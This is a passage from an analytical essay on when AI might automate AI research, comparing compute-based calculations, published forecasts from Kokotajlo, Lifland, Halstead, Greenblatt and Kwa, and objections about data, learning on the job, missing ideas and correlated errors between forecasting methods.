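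The two errors are probably correlated. Forecasters who underestimate how fast effective compute has been growing put both the requirement and the compute within reach too low, and the mistakes partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty falls to 1.73, and the two chances become 36% and 74%. Accounting for the fact that the 2026 runs have not reached the milestone makes even less difference, lowering the 69% by about two percentage points.

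### Help from partly automated research

The calculation treats the reach as fixed, but AI that does part of the research speeds up software progress, which increases the reach. In the central case, software contributes 2.8 OOMs between 2026 and 2030. If AI's help increased that by half, the reach would be 7.0 OOMs, and the two chances would rise from 39% to 64% and from 69% to 87%. Leaving out an effect of that size would change the chances as much as overestimating the median requirement by 1.4 OOMs.

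The size of the productivity gain from coding agents is uncertain. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa applied several economic models to the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic. He concluded that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive under every model, though some of his colleagues disagree. The AI Futures Model assumes that n times as many people work √n times as fast, so a twofold gain equals four times as many people, or a 75% automation share on Kwa's curve. His middle settings from February don't reach 75% until autumn 2027. If the note is right, Anthropic was more than a year ahead of that path.

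Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to expect less. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labour and experiment compute makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and Tadepalli thinks Anthropic did so. On that assumption, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%. The dependence on compute also matters for 2030, because growth in experiment compute will probably slow as chips become scarce.

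In 49% of the simulations in Tadepalli's earlier paper, AI's contribution kept research accelerating with no additional chips or people. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI becomes cheaper to run on the research tasks it already does. If these odds are about right, a single bell curve poorly describes how much effective compute will be within reach. In about half the cases, effective compute would rise increasingly far above the central estimate once AI did enough of the research, and in the other half AI's contribution would fade.

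How much AI helps also depends on the requirement, because AI speeds up research a lot when it is close to the milestone but only a little when it is far away. This speedup therefore adds most to the chance of reaching the requirement by 2030 when the requirement is slightly out of reach, and hardly anything when it is several orders of magnitude away.

### Published probabilities

Some forecasters give distributions instead of single dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the dates by which each of its three authors thinks there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an Automated Coder. They assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

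Earlier in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt gave the same milestone an 11% chance by the end of that year and 39% by the end of 2028. The last column of the table interpolates between the published points.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | Just over 90% |
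| Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | About 65% |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | About 55% |
| Greenblatt | Automated Coder | About December 2026 | Mid-2031 | – | Just under 50% |
| Kwa | 99% of research tasks | – | 2032 | – | About 20% |

The last figure is a rough reconstruction, because Kwa published a median and sample trajectories but no probability for 2030. With middle values for his other inputs, his model reaches 99% automation by the end of 2030 only if 1/v, which measures how slowly automation responds to effective compute, is below about 2.3. If his distribution for 1/v peaks in the middle of its range, the probability of that is about 17%, and variation in the other inputs raises the overall probability slightly. His milestone is also harder to reach than the Automated Coder. In the METR note presenting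 the model, he writes that he doesn't put much weight on the exact date because he hasn't thought much about the parameter values.

The formula's 39% and 69% are for the start of 2030. A run that finished at the end of the year would have about one more OOM of effective compute, which would raise the probabilities to 57% and 83%. These still leave out AI's help with research, which all the forecasts in the table are meant to include.

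Judgement shaped the published distributions as much as simulation did. Halstead's simulations gave about 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered these figures to 60% and 80%, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, by contrast, made his distribution slightly narrower than the model's because his three methods agreed. All these forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic, after which the three authors came to expect even a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

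### Why some forecasts extend past 2050

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Some of that difference arises because, as the AI Futures Project explains in a reply to a reader, compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly further in the future, so the same uncertainty about compute covers more years. At Kwa's starting rate of 1.1 OOMs a year, a requirement one OOM higher delays the milestone by 11 months. At the growth in compute and staff he assumes for 2058, and without counting AI's help, the same increase would delay it by almost five years.

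The requirement depends heavily on how the milestone is defined, especially if the automation curve approaches 100% without ever reaching it. With Kwa's middle values, the median requirement is 4.2 OOMs for automating 95% of research tasks, 6.2 for 99% and 9.1 for 99.9%. The formula then gives chances of 73%, 39% and 6%, respectively, that the requirement is within reach by the start of 2030.

Survey answers also depend on how the milestone is defined. In 2023, the median date AI academics gave for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Forecasters reply that this is a reason to choose a milestone with a practical meaning. For example, the uplift at which a company could do without its coders is fairly certain. That works for coding, but nobody has a comparable threshold for research taste.

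Automation could also progress quickly until AI does most of the work, then slow down because the remaining tasks are unusually hard. Halstead suggests this could happen if progress becomes "alignment bottlenecked", meaning that AI gains technical skill faster than it becomes honest and careful, so people still have to check its work. He notes that today's uplift already reflects this problem, but it could matter more as the other obstacles disappear.

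Kwa replies that slow automation alone doesn't produce a late date. His median is still 2034 if ideas run out nearly as fast as his range allows (β of 0.9), and it moves past 2036 only if automation is also near the slow end. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Most of what the sceptics believe falls under the first exception, so his claim is stronger about what models predict than about what will happen.

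Training data could run short, and Lifland expects this mainly where AI can't generate good practice tasks for itself. Kokotajlo replies that a company could learn from all the copies of its AI that customers use, which would partly make up for how much data current methods need. He is probably right about programming, since a computer can check the results. But customers' use would provide few reliable judgments of whether the AI chose good research directions, even if it made many such choices.

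### Learning on the job and finding new ideas

Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, because companies have overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He makes an exception for the claims that AI is worse than people at learning continually from its work and at learning from few examples. He would not be very surprised if AI had come only a small part of the way to human level in both.

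A new researcher becomes useful after months of absorbing a company's code, failed experiments and unwritten habits. A model whose weights stay fixed starts each task with only what it learned in training and what is in its notes. Kokotajlo thinks large collections of notes, frequent updates to the weights and quickly built training environments might substitute for learning on the job, at least in AI research. He also points out that AI could speed up research without being able to learn on the job, and that the faster research might then lead to AI that can.

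The second argument is better than the first, but it depends on AI being able to discover things. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

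The test so far uses a single published method, chosen because it worked, and most human researchers would probably not have found it either. Halstead also cites contrary preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The two results are compatible if AI is good at judging ideas when a clear answer exists but much worse at producing new ideas.

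Greenblatt makes a similar distinction within software. On large programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he expected AI to have a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% time horizon of hours or days. He thinks little current AI research consists of such jobs, although companies might reorganise it so that more does. How far they can do this is one of the main points on which early and late forecasts differ, and it depends little on training compute.

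In the extreme case, no amount of compute would be enough with present methods. Cotra's 10% probability that the requirement exceeds all her anchors includes this possibility. In December 2025, Kokotajlo still gave a 6% chance that human-level AI would not exist by 2050.

This possibility needs a separate term in the calculation, since a bell curve gives almost no weight to an infinite requirement. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an essential idea is missing, and that researchers have a 10% chance of finding it each year. They would find it within four years with a probability of 34%. The 69% then becomes

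69% × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.34) ≈ 55%

The inputs are invented, but they show how much the chance of a missing idea can lower the result. If that chance were only 10%, the result would be about 64%.

Kwa replies that companies have already found several ways to turn compute into ability, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and that one or two more would keep progress going. The record supports him, but each of those methods was new when companies adopted it, so a forecast that relies on another one depends partly on predicting a discovery.

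### Whether compute decides the date

Some critics object to using compute as the main variable at all. In most of the AI Futures Project's own simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards human-level AI. Any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain counts as software, so saying that AI will automate research at a certain level of effective compute may mean only that it will do so once it has improved enough.

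While chips, staff and abilities all grow steadily, a forecast based on effective compute gives nearly the same date as one that extends the trend over time. But a forecaster can use a model that includes compute to predict the effect of a chip shortage, a cap on training runs or a sudden increase in AI's help with research, which isn't possible by extending a trend over time. The predictions can still be wrong, but later events can test them.

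A narrower objection is that the models measure the wrong compute. If Tadepalli is right, a company's supply of chips for experiments determines how fast its software improves, and the size of its largest training run matters much less. Most of Anthropic's leading models of 2026 used only a small part of the company's chips, which fits this view. The milestone would then depend on total research compute over several years. There would still be a compute requirement, but the FLOP count of any one run would be a poor sign of how close a company was to meeting it.

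The AI Futures Project also defends compute-based forecasting by its track record. The group thinks Moravec's, Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have held up well compared with what most people probably expected at the time. But Moravec's record is mixed, because in 1999 he moved his date from 2010 to 2040. Forecasters who consider only his second date, or Kurzweil's 2029, are selecting the predictions that still look possible.

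### Why averaging the methods hides some of the uncertainty

Forecasters often combine several methods to avoid depending on one. The AI Futures Project mixes the distributions from its time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods, giving most weight to uplift. Combining methods protects against errors that differ between them but not against errors they share.

Suppose that each of three estimates of R has a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 2 / √3 ≈ 1.2. If half of each estimate's variance comes from an assumption that all three share, then

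σ² = 2 + 2/3

and σ is about 1.6. Treating the methods as independent would understate the remaining uncertainty by about 30%.

The group's three methods all use the same growth path for effective compute, assume that ability rises smoothly with it, and extend a trend that began with current AI methods. Mixing the distributions, as the group does, avoids the false precision of the simple average, but the mixture contains no case in which a shared assumption fails unless a forecaster adds one by hand, as Lifland and Halstead try to do by adjusting for unknown mistakes.

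The older estimates have the same problem, since Davidson and GATE both borrowed Cotra's requirement.

To see the effect on a probability, suppose that three methods each give a 90% chance by 2030, and that all three assume current methods are enough. Their average is also 90%. If that assumption has an 85% chance of being true, and the chance would be only 20% without it, the combined figure is

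0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 20% ≈ 80%

A shared error can also make forecasts too late. Lifland had moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. But the first large mistake he and his colleagues found, an underestimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic, meant the dates should be earlier.
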